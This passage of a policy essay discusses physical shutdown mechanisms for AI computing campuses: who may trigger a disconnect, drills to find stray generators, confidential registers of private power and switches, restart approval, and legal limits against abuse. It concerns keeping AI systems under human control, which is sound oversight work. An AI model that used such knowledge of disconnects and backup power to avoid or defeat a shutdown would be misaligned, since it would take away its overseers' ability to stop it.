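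Giving more people a shutdown switch also raises the risk of a mistaken shutdown. If each of ten people had a 1 percent chance a year of shutting down the campus without good reason, the chance that at least one would do so would be nearly 10 percent. Requiring two to agree would reduce the risk to less than half a percent if their errors were independent. But it would also slow a justified shutdown, so a reasonable compromise might let the operator's own staff act alone and require two outside officials to agree.

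Other customers could lose service even if the switch worked perfectly. Financial institutions lost services after the strikes on Amazon's data centers, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. A cloud campus may also serve hospitals or emergency services. A separate disconnect for each building would help if the owner kept those customers' work in different buildings from experimental AI models and arranged for another site to take it over. Shutting down one building at a time would also give the private plant time to adjust to the falling load.

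### Drills and disclosure

An owner might discover only in an emergency that its disconnect leaves a forgotten generator supplying half the chips. Regular drills would reveal this and could also measure how much computing the campus can carry without the grid, much as the Army's tests do for its bases.

A four-hour drill at a 500 MW campus would cost about $2.3–2.7 million in lost revenue at Thomas's rate. Two drills a year would take less than 0.1 percent of the campus's operating time, and the owner could reduce the cost by combining them with planned maintenance. Drills carry some risk of damaging equipment, so the owner might start with one building and save the model's state beforehand.

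Officials can't plan a shutdown if they don't know what generators a campus has. A useful register would list the private plants, backup generators, fuel stores and manual disconnects at every campus, including those that don't use the grid. PJM's new registry will cover some of this for grid customers but may miss off-grid sites. The detailed entries would need to stay confidential, since the locations of valves and switches would help an attacker. A public summary could still show how much private capacity exists and whether each owner has carried out its drills.

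### Permission to restart

A shutdown achieves little if the owner can restart the chips an hour later. After the fire in the UAE, Amazon had to wait for permission to restore power. US reactor owners also need approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to restart after exceeding a safety limit. An independent authority could similarly keep the power off at an AI campus by locking the disconnect open until specialists had found the fault and checked that the owner had fixed it.

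Officials could abuse an authority like this, for example to silence a chatbot before an election, punish a company that had refused a government contract or help a competitor. Participants in two of the exercises run by Smith and colleagues raised concerns about security and civil rights when they discussed shutdown switches. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand government authority over AI.

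Strict time limits on shutdowns would reduce the danger. For example, the law could let officials keep a campus shut for 72 hours on written evidence of a specific threat and require a judge to approve any extension. At a 500 MW campus, a mistaken three-day shutdown would cost the owner about $42–48 million in revenue. The law could require the government to compensate the owner if a court found that officials had acted without good reason.
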